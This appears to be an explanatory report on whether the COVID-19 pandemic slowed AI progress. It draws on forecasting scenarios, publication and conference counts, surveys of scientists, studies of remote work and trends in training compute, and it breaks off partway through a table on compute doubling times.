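# AI Progress During the COVID-19 Pandemic: Did a Global Crisis Slow It Down?

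## What is a crisis slowdown, and why test the idea on the pandemic?

The COVID-19 pandemic closed universities, halted most international travel and caused a global recession, but it destroyed almost no laboratories, chip factories or data centres. The years from 2020 to 2022 can therefore help show whether a severe crisis slows progress in artificial intelligence (AI) when the buildings and machines behind it survive.

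The answer matters to forecasters because a prediction about AI in twenty years usually assumes that no major crisis will occur in that time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, point out that a once-a-century event has about an 18% chance of occurring in any twenty-year period. They list severe pandemics, war and economic depression among the events that could delay highly capable AI by years.

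People who worry about the dangers of AI also have a stake, though it is less clear which outcome they should hope for. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. But it also prolongs humanity's exposure to other threats, such as those from synthetic biology, which an aligned superhuman AI might reduce.

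Writers on AI have also used the pandemic as an analogy. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna (2020) took governments' late response to the virus as a guide to how institutions might handle warning signs from advanced AI. That question concerns political competence rather than the pace of research.

### Definitions

A *crisis slowdown* is a fall in the pace of AI progress, relative to what would have happened otherwise, caused by a disaster rather than a decision to slow down. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from the research group AI Impacts, discusses deliberate slowdowns, such as an agreement among researchers to halt a category of work until they have strong confidence in its safety. Such an agreement lets people choose which work to halt, while a disaster affects safety researchers and chip designers alike, in proportions that nobody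 chose.

A *non-destructive crisis* disrupts work, trade and health but leaves laboratories, chip factories, data centres and most skilled people intact. The idea has some backing in economic history. Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2020), in *Longer-Run Economic Consequences of Pandemics*, traced rates of return on assets back to the fourteenth century and found that they stayed low for decades after major pandemics, but not after wars. They attribute the difference to wars destroying capital, which pandemics leave intact. After a pandemic, workers may be scarce and savers cautious, but the machines and land remain.

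Their results do not transfer directly to AI, because the record since the fourteenth century includes plagues that killed a large part of the workforce, and COVID-19 was far less deadly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call it a "mild" pandemic and put the toll of the 1918 influenza at roughly ten times as high.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the pandemic. Nobody can observe it, so every claim about a slowdown depends on an estimate. Growth figures alone cannot show whether a crisis slowed a field. Suppose researchers in some field published 1,000 papers in the year before a crisis, and their output had been growing by 30% a year. Without the crisis they would have published 1,300 the next year, but they published 1,170. Output grew by 17%, yet the field is 10% below its counterfactual and about five months behind. This estimate assumes that growth would have stayed at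 30%. If growth would have fallen to 17% anyway, the crisis did not slow the field.

The *differential effect* of a crisis is its effect on safety work minus its effect on capabilities work. *Capabilities work* is research and engineering that makes AI systems more able. *Safety work* is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Researchers draw the line between them in different places, so any count should come with its definition. Suppose the 1,170 papers are all capabilities work, and a much smaller group of safety researchers publishes 40 papers instead of 50. Safety work is then 20% short and capabilities work is 10% short, so the differential effect is minus ten percentage points. Advanced AI would come later, but safety work would have fallen behind relative to capabilities work. The argument that a delay gives more time for alignment assumes that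 safety researchers can use that time.

### How a pandemic could reach AI research

AI progress depends on researchers' time, ideas, training compute, chips, money and the movement of people. A pandemic could affect each of these differently, and some of the effects could either slow progress or speed it up.

Researchers lose time to illness, to caring for children while schools are closed, and to moving their teaching online. They gain some back by commuting and traveling less. The effect depends heavily on the kind of work, because researchers can write machine-learning code at home but need a lab to build robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also list the deaths of key researchers as a way a severe pandemic could delay AI.

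Ideas are harder to trace. Some come out of chance meetings and new collaborations, which lockdowns cut off. Tim Hwang, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned early on in *The Impact of COVID-19 on the ML Research Field* (2020) that fear of travel might keep participation low at the main machine-learning conferences even after lockdowns eased. Visa limits were another concern, because students and researchers move constantly between universities and companies in different countries. Such damage would appear late, since a doctoral student who could not enter a country in 2020 would leave a gap in the publications of 2022 or 2023 rather than in that year's.

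*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs on specialised chips in data centres, and engineers can start and supervise it remotely, so a stay-at-home order need not interrupt it. A crisis is more likely to slow training by squeezing budgets. In June 2020, Tech Brew (2020) noted that training a state-of-the-art model cost laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind millions of dollars in computing. A company short of cash can cancel such spending.

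A crisis can also slow AI progress by delaying deliveries of hardware when chips are in short supply. Lockdowns, border closures and staff shortages can disrupt the supply chain within weeks. Lower investment in new chip factories reduces supply years later, because the factories take years to build. Pandemics and wars differ most in how they affect hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that war can destroy data centres, power plants, chip factories and the sites, sometimes the only ones on Earth, that make critical parts for those factories. Their list for pandemics includes recession, lost investment and disrupted supply chains, but no physical destruction.

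A crisis could either reduce or increase funding for AI. A recession shrinks the revenue that pays for speculative research. But a government rescue lowers the cost of borrowing, which favours companies whose profits are far in the future, as those of most AI companies were. Customers might also want more automation when their own staff cannot come to work.

### The pandemic from March 2020 to the end of 2022

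On 11 March 2020 the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) called COVID-19 a pandemic, in remarks published by the WHO's office for the Americas (PAHO, 2020). Italy had locked down the whole country that week. By the end of March, India, much of Europe and many American states had ordered people to stay at home.

Office and research work moved online within weeks. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied long-term risks including those from AI, reported in its January to March update that everybody was working from home (FHI, 2020).

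The health emergency quickly became an economic one. In April 2020, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cut its forecast of world growth by 6.3 percentage points. *Tracking Economic and Financial Policies During COVID-19* (Kirti, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls this cut unprecedented.

Governments responded with measures that the IMF valued at $10.8 trillion by mid-June 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fiscal and Monetary Policy Initiatives by Major Economies to Address COVID-19*. Half of that was spending and revenue measures, and half was loans, equity injections and guarantees. By 11 September the total had reached $11.7 trillion, close to 12% of world GDP, according to Nairametrics (2021). Central banks lowered interest rates, opened new lending facilities and relaxed the capital rules for banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Economic Effects of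 COVID-19* (2020) lists the relaxed capital rules among the steps that could free up an estimated $5 trillion.

Vaccination began in December 2020, and richer countries reopened in stages during 2021, though many technology companies kept some form of remote work. By then carmakers and electronics firms could not get enough chips. The pandemic only partly caused the shortage, which lasted through 2021 and well into 2022. China kept using lockdowns longer than most countries. It closed Shanghai for about two months in the spring of 2022 and dropped most of its restrictions that December. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 4% by December, ending a period of cheap borrowing.

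The events that followed the outbreak complicate any estimate of its effect. Without the pandemic there would have been no lockdowns and no $11.7 trillion rescue, so the estimate has to be of their net effect, and the rescue may have cancelled part of the harm. The 2022 rate rises are harder to attribute to the pandemic, because the inflation behind them came partly from the rescue and disrupted supply, and partly from Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

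### Three scenarios from July 2020

In the summer of 2020, it was still unclear how the pandemic would affect AI progress. Some feared another AI "winter", the field's name for the two earlier periods when funding and interest dried up. Tech Brew wrote in June that progress might be slowing, but it saw no winter because larger companies and investors were still making deals. At the end of August, François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the deep-learning software Keras, said that somewhat fewer people were doing deep learning than six months earlier, the first such drop since at least 2010. He did not consider this a winter either (The Next Web, 2020).

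Hwang's post of 27 July 2020 made the uncertainty testable. It was part of Foretell, a forecasting project that CSET had launched in June, citing the pandemic as one reason. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) explains the method. An expert describes a *scenario*, a broad picture of the world three to seven years ahead, and breaks it down into *predictors*, trends that would point towards it. Each predictor gets one or more *metrics*, quantities that anyone can look up within three to 18 months. A crowd of volunteers then forecasts the metrics. By October 2020 about 1,000 people had registered, most of them graduate students (Page, Aiken and Murdick, *Future Indices*, 2020).

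Hwang described three ways the field might go. In the first, a good economy had been paying for speculative research and an overheated job market, and the contraction would bring an AI winter. In the second, total output would stay roughly steady while funders moved money between topics. Hwang suggested that fairness, AI ethics and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward, might decline. In the third, demand for tracing the virus, finding cures and "virus-proofing" businesses would bring a "spring", with investment at its earlier level and more hiring.

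| Scenario | Predictors | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| AI "winter" | Less research, less interaction between researchers, less hiring | AI publications; new coauthor pairings (pending); job postings for machine-learning roles |
| Reshuffled agenda | Less work on reinforcement learning, fairness and AI ethics | Share of AI publications on reinforcement learning (pending); share on fairness (pending); corporate press releases about AI ethics |
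| AI "spring" | More research, more hiring, a growing industry | AI publications; job postings for machine-learning roles; money raised by AI companies |

Hwang marked three of the seven metrics as pending. One of these, new coauthor pairings, is the only metric on the list that relates to how researchers meet and exchange ideas. The list includes nothing on training compute or chips. The closest it comes to safety work is fairness and ethics, which only partly overlap with that field.

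The metrics that did become questions had exact definitions. One question on publications, from the Foretell archive now kept by RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020), covered papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between July and September 2020. A paper counted if it had any of five labels: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, or robotics. In its final forecast, the crowd put a 56% chance on a total between 10,000 and 12,000 and a 25% chance on a higher total.

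Forecasters were less sure about jobs. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many postings for U.S. jobs requiring machine learning skills* (2020), they gave a 34% chance of between 20,000 and 35,000 postings in the same quarter and a 38% chance of between 35,000 and 50,000. The funding question matches Hwang's list least closely. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much funding will private U.S. tech companies raise* (2020) covers every private American company in software, hardware, internet services or information technology, a far wider group than the AI companies on Hwang's list.

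### Why predictions made in advance are a better test

Someone who already knows a result can usually find a story to fit it. Hwang listed a fall in AI hiring as a sign of winter. In March 2021, Stanford HAI's *The 2021 AI Index* (2021) reported the first drop ever in American AI hiring and interpreted it as a sign that the industry was maturing, in an announcement titled "Major Growth Despite the Pandemic". That interpretation may well be right, since hiring rose worldwide and private investment increased. But it was made after the result was known, and a rise in hiring could have been taken as evidence of growth just as easily. A prediction made in July 2020 can't be adjusted to fit later results.

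Forecasters can be scored only on specific, falsifiable questions, as Founders Pledge notes in its guide to forecasting, but such questions tend to be narrower than the ones decision-makers care about. For example, a count of papers is a proxy for research and doesn't measure their quality.

Hwang's predictors also have a weakness, because they only track whether a quantity rises or falls. The invented field that went from 1,000 papers to 1,170 would count towards a spring, although it published a tenth fewer papers than it would have without the crisis. Foretell's scoring method avoids this problem by extending the historical trend forward and measuring how far the actual figure lands from it, a gap that Page and colleagues call the *trend departure*. To make different metrics comparable, they divide the gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range in which one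 would expect the figure based on past data.

CSET gives trade between the United States and China in 2020 as a worked example. The trend pointed to $635 billion, the interval was $151 billion wide, and the actual figure was $560 billion:

(560 − 635) / 151 ≈ −0.5

CSET calls a score between 0.3 and 1, whether positive or negative, a moderate departure, and admits that the boundaries are arbitrary. It later scored AI publications at −0.4 and new funding for startups at zero on the same scale.

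A trend gives a rough estimate of what would have happened without the crisis, but a departure from it does not identify a cause. Trade between the two countries was already $109 billion below its projection in 2019, before the pandemic began. A shortfall in 2020 could also be partly due to causes other than the pandemic.

The crowd's odds need more caution than the projections because the questions on publications and job postings stayed open until the quarter they covered had ended, so late forecasters could see part of the answer. CSET acknowledged the problem and recalculated the forecasts from earlier dates where the risk seemed high, which made no material difference in any case it checked. The wording of both questions dates from May and June 2020, before the quarter started.

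## Did AI researchers produce less?

AI researchers as a group published more in 2020 than in 2019, and most publication counts kept rising through 2022. But surveys of scientists found that many lost research time in the spring of 2020 and that they started far fewer new projects than usual that year. Total output can still grow when this happens, because papers published in a given year mostly report work that began earlier.

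### Publication counts

The first sign of an AI winter on Hwang's list was a drop in publications, but according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), AI journal publications grew by 34.5% from 2019 to 2020, up from 19.6% the year before. Researchers also posted 34,736 AI papers on arXiv in 2020, more than six times as many as in 2015. Robotics papers on arXiv grew by 35.8% in 2020, faster than any other category in the count, even though many universities had closed their labs for part of the year.

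Hwang had also worried that fear of travel would keep people away from conferences. The conferences went online, and attendance at nine of them almost doubled in 2020. But organisers told Stanford HAI that online attendance was hard to measure. One robotics conference let people watch its talks for up to three months, which inflated its total. Attendance fell when the conferences went back to being in-person only. Watching a talk from home is also weak evidence of research activity.

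Growth in journal papers then seems to fade. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives an increase of 14.8% from 2020 to 2021, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 4.5% from 2021 to 2022. These figures and the 34.5% for 2020 come from three different data sets, so the decline may not reflect delayed damage from the pandemic. The 2020 figure is based on Microsoft Academic Graph, Microsoft's database of papers. For the 2023 edition, CSET merged several databases, including a large Chinese one, and searched for Chinese-language papers with a list of keywords. For the 2024 edition, CSET dropped the Chinese database, added others and changed the software that decides whether a paper is about AI.

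These changes matter a great deal. For example, Popular Science reported the 2021 total from the 2022 edition, and the next two editions replaced it with very different numbers.

| Edition of the AI Index | All AI publications in 2021 | AI conference papers in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 334,497 | not compared here |
| 2023 | about 496,000 | 85,094, down 20.4% from the 2019 peak |
| 2024 | about 240,000 (worked back from the 2022 total) | 31,629, up 39% from 2020 |

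Conference paper counts are poor evidence of a slowdown, because whether they fell depends on the database used. In the 2023 edition, conference papers peaked in 2019 and were down by a fifth in 2021. Some of that fall could be real, because meetings were cancelled or postponed. For example, the organisers of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence moved their 2020 meeting to January 2021. But under the revised method, conference papers rose from 22,727 in 2020 to 31,629 in 2021 and 41,174 in 2022.

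The 2024 edition also reports the slowest growth in the record, a rise of only 1.1% in total AI publications in 2022. Journal and conference papers both grew faster, so either other kinds of publication shrank or more papers were counted in two categories, which the method allows. Stanford HAI advises caution with these data because databases are slow to add publications from recent years.

Counts that use the same method every year show the trend more reliably. *The state of global AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. Annual output grew by 121% over the period, or about 17% a year on average. Robotics grew by only 54%, so its strong 2020 on arXiv was not typical. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023), which uses a separate data set, also shows a consistent rise in AI papers between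 2013 and 2022.

The counts rule out a collapse, but output may still have fallen short of the earlier trend. CSET's score of −0.4 for AI publications suggests a moderate shortfall.

### Publication lag

*Publication lag* is the delay between doing research and its appearance in publication counts. It is short in machine learning compared with other sciences, but still long enough to make 2020 counts a poor test of whether researchers produced less during the pandemic.

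Two of the field's three main general conferences in 2020 had submission deadlines before the lockdowns began. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) met online in late April, but authors had submitted their papers by the end of September 2019, before anybody had heard of the virus. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) met in July, with a deadline in early February. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) met in December, with a deadline in early June. Even those authors had spent less than three months working from home, and many must have been finishing projects from the previous winter.

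Journals take even longer to publish research, since peer review alone can take many months. Much of the 34.5% growth in journal papers in 2020 therefore reflects research done before the pandemic, in 2019 or earlier.

Submissions measure research activity more directly than published papers because they do not depend on reviewers. By the organisers' counts, NeurIPS received about 6,700 submissions in 2019 and about 9,500 in 2020, a rise of roughly 40%, which was close to the previous year's growth. Submissions fell to about 9,100 in 2021, then rose to about 10,400 in 2022. The 2021 decline is consistent with researchers having used the first lockdown to finish old work and then run short of new results, but also with growth of 40% a year being unsustainable. Data from one conference cannot show which explanation is right, but because the decline came in 2021, that year and 2022 matter more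 than 2020 for judging the pandemic's effect.

### Research time and new projects

Surveys can detect a disruption before it shows up in the publication record. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham et al., 2020) reports a survey of scientists in the United States and Europe whose email addresses were taken from journal articles. The first emails went out on 13 April 2020, and within a week 4,535 faculty members and other heads of research projects had completed the survey. They reported their working hours before the pandemic and at the time of the survey, and how they divided those hours.

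The average working week had fallen from 61.4 hours to 54.4. Most of the lost hours came from research time, which fell by 24.4%, while teaching time fell by only 1.9%. The changes varied widely, however, and about a fifth of the scientists were spending more time on research than before.

Computer science was among the fields that lost the least research time, along with mathematics, statistics and economics. Fields that depend on laboratories and time-sensitive experiments, such as biochemistry and chemistry, lost 30 to 40% of theirs. Losses differed by as much as fourfold between the most and least affected fields. This fits the expectation that people who need only a computer can keep working at home.

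A person's household could matter about as much as their field. With field and other characteristics held constant, having a child under five was associated with a further 15.8% fall in research time. A machine-learning professor with a toddler may therefore have lost about as much time as a chemist without one. Changes in research time varied far more among individuals in the same field than between field averages.

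Most of the lost working time had returned by January 2021. That month, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey with a new sample drawn in the same way, for *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*. Several of them had also worked on the first survey. Total working time was 2.2 hours a week below its pre-pandemic level, compared with 7.1 hours in April 2020. This time they also asked how many papers each scientist had published and submitted in 2019 and 2020, and how many projects each had started.

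About a third of the respondents had worked on COVID-19 during 2020, and their output hardly changed. The others reported losses that grew larger the closer one looks to the beginning of a project:

| Scientists who did not work on COVID-19 | Change reported |
|---|---|
| Total working time | −5% |
| New publications | −9% |
| New submissions | −15% |
| New projects | −36% |

In a normal year these scientists started about three projects each, so the loss was roughly one project per person. Across the whole sample, the share who started no projects rose from 9% in 2019 to 27% in 2020.

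Unlike the early loss of research time, the fall in new projects was similar across fields. After adjusting for personal characteristics and for work on COVID-19, Gao and colleagues found that only one field, biochemistry, did significantly worse than average. If the result holds for computer science, being able to work from home protected researchers' hours but not their supply of new projects. However, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for computer scientists. *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), a preprint by Gao, Yin and colleagues, gives the January sample as 2,447 people, or about 120 for each of the 20 fields on the questionnaire.

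Both surveys have more serious weaknesses as evidence about AI. Few people answered either survey. Myers and colleagues estimate that about 1.6% of people responded to theirs, partly because spam filters caught many invitations. Scientists with striking experiences to report may have been more likely to reply. The analyses also leave out doctoral students and people at for-profit companies, who do much of the work in machine learning. A student without children, or an engineer at Google, may have had a very different year from a professor.

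### New coauthors

Gao and colleagues measured something close to Hwang's pending metric of new coauthor pairings, but for science as a whole, using about 9.5 million articles and preprints from 2019 and 2020. For each paper, they checked whether each pair of authors had published together before. If Alice has written papers with Barbara and with Cindy, but Barbara and Cindy have never published together, a paper by all three has one new pair out of three.

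The share of new pairs fell by about 5% from its 2019 level on papers unrelated to COVID-19, but rose by roughly 40% on COVID-19 papers. Among preprints outside COVID-19, the decline was clearer in the second half of 2020 than in the first, as one would expect if lockdowns were preventing new collaborations. The share had been stable or rising slightly in earlier years.

There is no equivalent figure for AI alone. The closest is a count of AI papers written jointly by researchers in the United States and China, the two countries that collaborate most on AI research. Stanford HAI found that the count grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the smallest annual increase since 2010. Closed borders may have contributed, but visa limits and relations between the two governments, which had begun to worsen before the pandemic, may have as well.

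### How output can rise while new work falls

Suppose a research group starts three projects a year and publishes a paper on each the following year. In 2020 it starts only two. It still publishes the three papers from its 2019 projects, and since nobody can travel, its members also write up an old data set. The group's output rises from three papers to four while the number of new projects falls by a third. In 2021 it has two papers to publish.

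Gao and colleagues suggest that scientists took steps such as reviving old projects and submitting drafts earlier than they otherwise would have. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not ask scientists where their 2020 papers came from.

Growth in the number of authors can also hide a drop in how much each one publishes. If a field gains 15% more authors and each publishes 5% fewer papers, total output rises by about 9%. Something like this seems to have happened across science. In the preprint, Gao and colleagues report that scientists together published more papers in 2020 than in 2019, even excluding COVID-19 research. But among established authors, those who had published every year since 2015, the ones who did not work on COVID-19 published slightly fewer papers each. AI was attracting newcomers quickly at the time, so its total output could have hidden a larger drop per person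 than the total in a field with a stable workforce.

The longer projects take, the longer the loss stays hidden. In biology, a missing project from 2020 might leave a gap in publications in 2023. Many machine learning projects go from idea to submission in under a year, so most of the gap should have appeared in 2021. NeurIPS submissions were flat that year, which is consistent with a gap. The recovery in 2022 suggests that the gap was brief, at least in the number of papers. Paper counts cannot show whether any of the missing projects would have been unusually important.

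### Remote work and new ideas

One plausible reason for the fall in new projects is that people come up with fewer ideas together when they meet only by video. The best evidence for this is an experiment in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (Brucks and Levav, 2022), in which 602 people worked in pairs to think of creative uses for an everyday object, either in the same room or over video. Pairs in the same room produced 16.8 ideas on average and pairs on video 14.7, about 12% fewer. The gap was about 15% for ideas that judges rated as creative. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,490 engineers who worked on new product ideas for a telecommunications company in five countries, and again found fewer ideas over video.

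They attribute this to people on a video call keeping their eyes on the screen, which narrows their focus and, in turn, their thinking. Pairs on video did no worse, however, at choosing the best idea from the list. This difference matters for research, where coming up with a project takes far less time than carrying it out.

Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, studied the emails, messages, calls and meetings of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. These records show changes across a large organisation over months, which an experiment of an hour or less cannot do. The researchers compared employees who switched to remote work with those who had already worked from home before the pandemic, to separate the effect of remote work from the pandemic's other effects. They estimate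 that the switch cut the share of collaboration time employees spent with people outside their usual groups by about a quarter. Employees also added fewer new contacts and relied more on messages than on live conversation. The study did not measure how this affected the quality of anybody's work.

Distance may also affect which discoveries a team makes. *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patents from several decades. It counted a work as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without also citing the older work it drew on, a sign that it had replaced what came before. Teams spread over different cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place, and their members spent less of their effort on conceiving the research and more on technical tasks. Most of these dispersed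 teams chose to work at a distance before 2020, so the result is little direct evidence about colleagues whom a lockdown separated for a year. The result is also disputed, since *Disrupting Science* (2022), a working paper Frey wrote with Chen and Presidente, found that the disadvantage of distance had disappeared by the 2010s, as digital tools improved.

The Microsoft study is probably the most relevant to machine learning, because it covers professional software developers at a company with a large AI research division during the pandemic. Its finding also fits the drop in new coauthors. The experiment on ideas should apply to AI researchers as much as to anyone else, since it concerns how two people talk to each other. But a loss of 12 to 15% in one brainstorming session need not mean a similar loss over a year, because people can also think alone, and a lab usually has more ideas than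 it has time to test.

Machine learning also had some protection that other fields lacked. Its researchers already read each other's work as preprints, months before formal publication, and shared code on GitHub, where Stanford HAI found that the number of AI projects rose consistently from 2011 to 2023. A researcher in lockdown could read about a new method and run its code the same day. This helps most with extending existing methods and is less useful to a student who has not yet found a supervisor or a research problem.

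In the survey *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers’ career prospects*, 435 early-career researchers described the most important lasting change in how they worked. Of these, 24 mentioned the loss of face-to-face contact and 18 mentioned better chances to collaborate online.

### AI research on COVID-19

Some AI researchers shifted their work to COVID-19. *Questioning the impact of AI and interdisciplinarity in science* (Abbonato, Bianchini and colleagues, 2023) found more than 10,000 papers that combined AI with COVID-19 in a large open collection of research on the disease. By July 2021 such papers made up nearly 7% of all new COVID-19 research. The most common use was medical imaging, where researchers trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays and CT scans.

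This was a small diversion for AI as a field. Even on the lowest count above, about 240,000 AI publications a year, 10,000 papers over a year and a half were about 3% of the total. AI researchers probably spent a smaller share of their own time on this work, since many of the authors were doctors or epidemiologists who had picked up AI methods. By comparison, about a third of the scientists Gao and colleagues surveyed worked on COVID-19 in some way.

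The work had little influence. Abbonato and colleagues found that papers by teams with more AI experience received fewer citations and less online attention, after adjusting for the authors' past record and the topic. Papers whose references drew on a wide range of disciplines received more of both. Citations measure attention rather than usefulness, but reviews of the medical evidence were more critical.

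*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed papers from the first nine months of 2020 that used machine learning on chest images. The search found 2,212 papers, of which 62 passed the checks for quality and documentation. The reviewers judged none of the models in those 62 ready for hospital use. One common mistake was to take the images of people who were healthy or had other illnesses from a collection of young children's scans. Since the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could score well just by telling adults from children.

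Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review they updated as new papers appeared. By early 2021 it covered 232 models, some based on machine learning and others on conventional statistics. The reviewers judged nearly all of them to be at high or unclear risk of bias and found only two promising enough to test further.

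In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined which parts of an X-ray such models relied on. These included text markers at the edge of the image and the patient's position, which differed between the hospitals that had supplied the data. The models' accuracy dropped sharply when they were tested on X-rays from other hospitals.

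## Did the training of large models slow down?

Companies kept training large models throughout the pandemic, some during lockdowns. The compute used to train the largest models grew more slowly in the early 2020s than in the mid-2010s, but most estimates date the change to around 2018, before the pandemic. The only slowdown that coincided with the pandemic was among language models, and it has a plausible unrelated cause.

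### The largest models from 2020 to 2023

The table lists six large language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions or write. It gives the compute used to train them in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | When training took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | Between January and May 2020 |
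| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 | Not published |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 | November and December 2020 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 | Not published |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | Not published |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 64 | Ended in August 2022 |

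The GPT-3 figure comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which used OpenAI's own measurements. The four figures below it follow from a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly the measured value. Other counting methods give somewhat different results. For example, DeepMind's count for Gopher in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) includes calculations repeated to save memory, which add about a third.

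The figure for GPT-4 is much less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's training compute, citing competition and safety, so the table uses an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI.

None of the six runs is known to have ended before the lockdowns, though GPT-3's may have. Patterson and colleagues date it only to 2020 and calculate that it took about 15 days on 10,000 chips. OpenAI still had to test the model on dozens of tasks before publishing its results in late May, so training probably ended before the lockdowns or soon after they began. OpenAI must have planned and paid for most of the project before the lockdowns. Google certainly trained two other large models before them, T5 in September 2019 and the chatbot Meena that December.

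Google also trained a translation model called GShard in April 2020, when much of the world was under stay-at-home orders, and the much larger Switch Transformer in October. Gopher's training followed in November and December and took 920 hours in a data centre in Georgia. These runs show that engineers could train large models while offices were closed, but not how many other runs companies postponed or made smaller.

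Part of the seventeen-month gap between the release of GPT-3 and that of the next model in the table was a delay in publication. Gopher, which used 1.6 times the compute of GPT-3, had finished training by the end of 2020, but DeepMind did not publish it for another year. The release dates alone therefore look more like a slowdown, and outsiders could not see the delay at the time.

### How researchers fit a growth trend

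Training compute grows by multiplication, so researchers fit a straight line to its logarithm:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its release date in years, and b is the growth rate in powers of ten per year. Researchers choose a and b to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the line and the models. Compute then grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year, and its *doubling time* is 0.301/b years. If b is 0.6, compute grows about fourfold each year and doubles about every six months.

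Training compute rose about 64-fold in the 2.8 years between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, or 4.4x a year. But a growth rate calculated from only two models depends on the choice of models, and a single unusually expensive project can change it greatly.

With more models, researchers can also estimate how uncertain the line is. In a standard method, the *bootstrap*, they draw a new sample at random from the original data, so that some models appear twice and others not at all, and fit the line again. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, did this 1,000 times. They also multiplied each compute figure by a random number between a half and two, because two ways of estimating the same model's compute can differ by that much. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting growth rates.

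Researchers look for a slowdown by letting the trend line bend at some date. Epoch AI tries many dates and keeps the one that scores best on a formula that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. It repeats this on the bootstrap samples to get intervals for the date of the bend and the growth rates.

This method is poorly suited to finding a short disruption. Epoch AI allows only one bend in the trend and requires at least ten models on each side of it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) identifies only 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. That is about five a year, so ten models cover roughly two years. A fall in 2020 followed by a recovery in 2021 would not show up as a bend.

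### When did growth slow?

In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, published in April 2021, Lyzhov argued that the compute used in the largest training runs had almost stopped growing. In 2018, OpenAI had found that it was doubling every 3.4 months. Lyzhov added later models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. GPT-3 had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind published in 2017. To be on OpenAI's trend line, a new model would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

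A reader commented that disruptions to supply and demand might be one cause of the stall and that it might be temporary. The comparison that made the stall look so severe ends with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020. The latest estimate of its training date that fits that release is early 2020, so nearly all of the time between the two models compared fell before the pandemic. Only the 11 months before Lyzhov's post, when nobody published a larger model, could reflect the pandemic's effects, and Gopher had already finished training in secret by the time of the post.

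Sevilla and colleagues explained the stall differently. They collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and argued that, from late 2015, a few large companies began spending far more on some models than the earlier trend suggested. Lyzhov had compared an early one of these expensive models with a later one. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends to the two groups and found that training compute doubled every 9.9 months in the 16 large-scale models and every 5.7 months in the 72 regular-scale ones.

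The researchers are not sure that the difference is real. The 95% intervals, 7.7 to 17.1 months and 4.3 to 9.0 months, overlap slightly. The choice of large-scale models was also partly subjective, because the researchers first picked them by eye and then found a numerical threshold that matched. Other thresholds gave similar results, with doubling times of 10 to 12 months.

The 9.9 months cannot reveal an effect of the pandemic, because it comes from one line through models released between 2015 and early 2022. An appendix is more useful. To compare their results with OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues split the data at December 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaZero:

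| Doubling time | Before December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale models | 3.0 months | 8.7 months |
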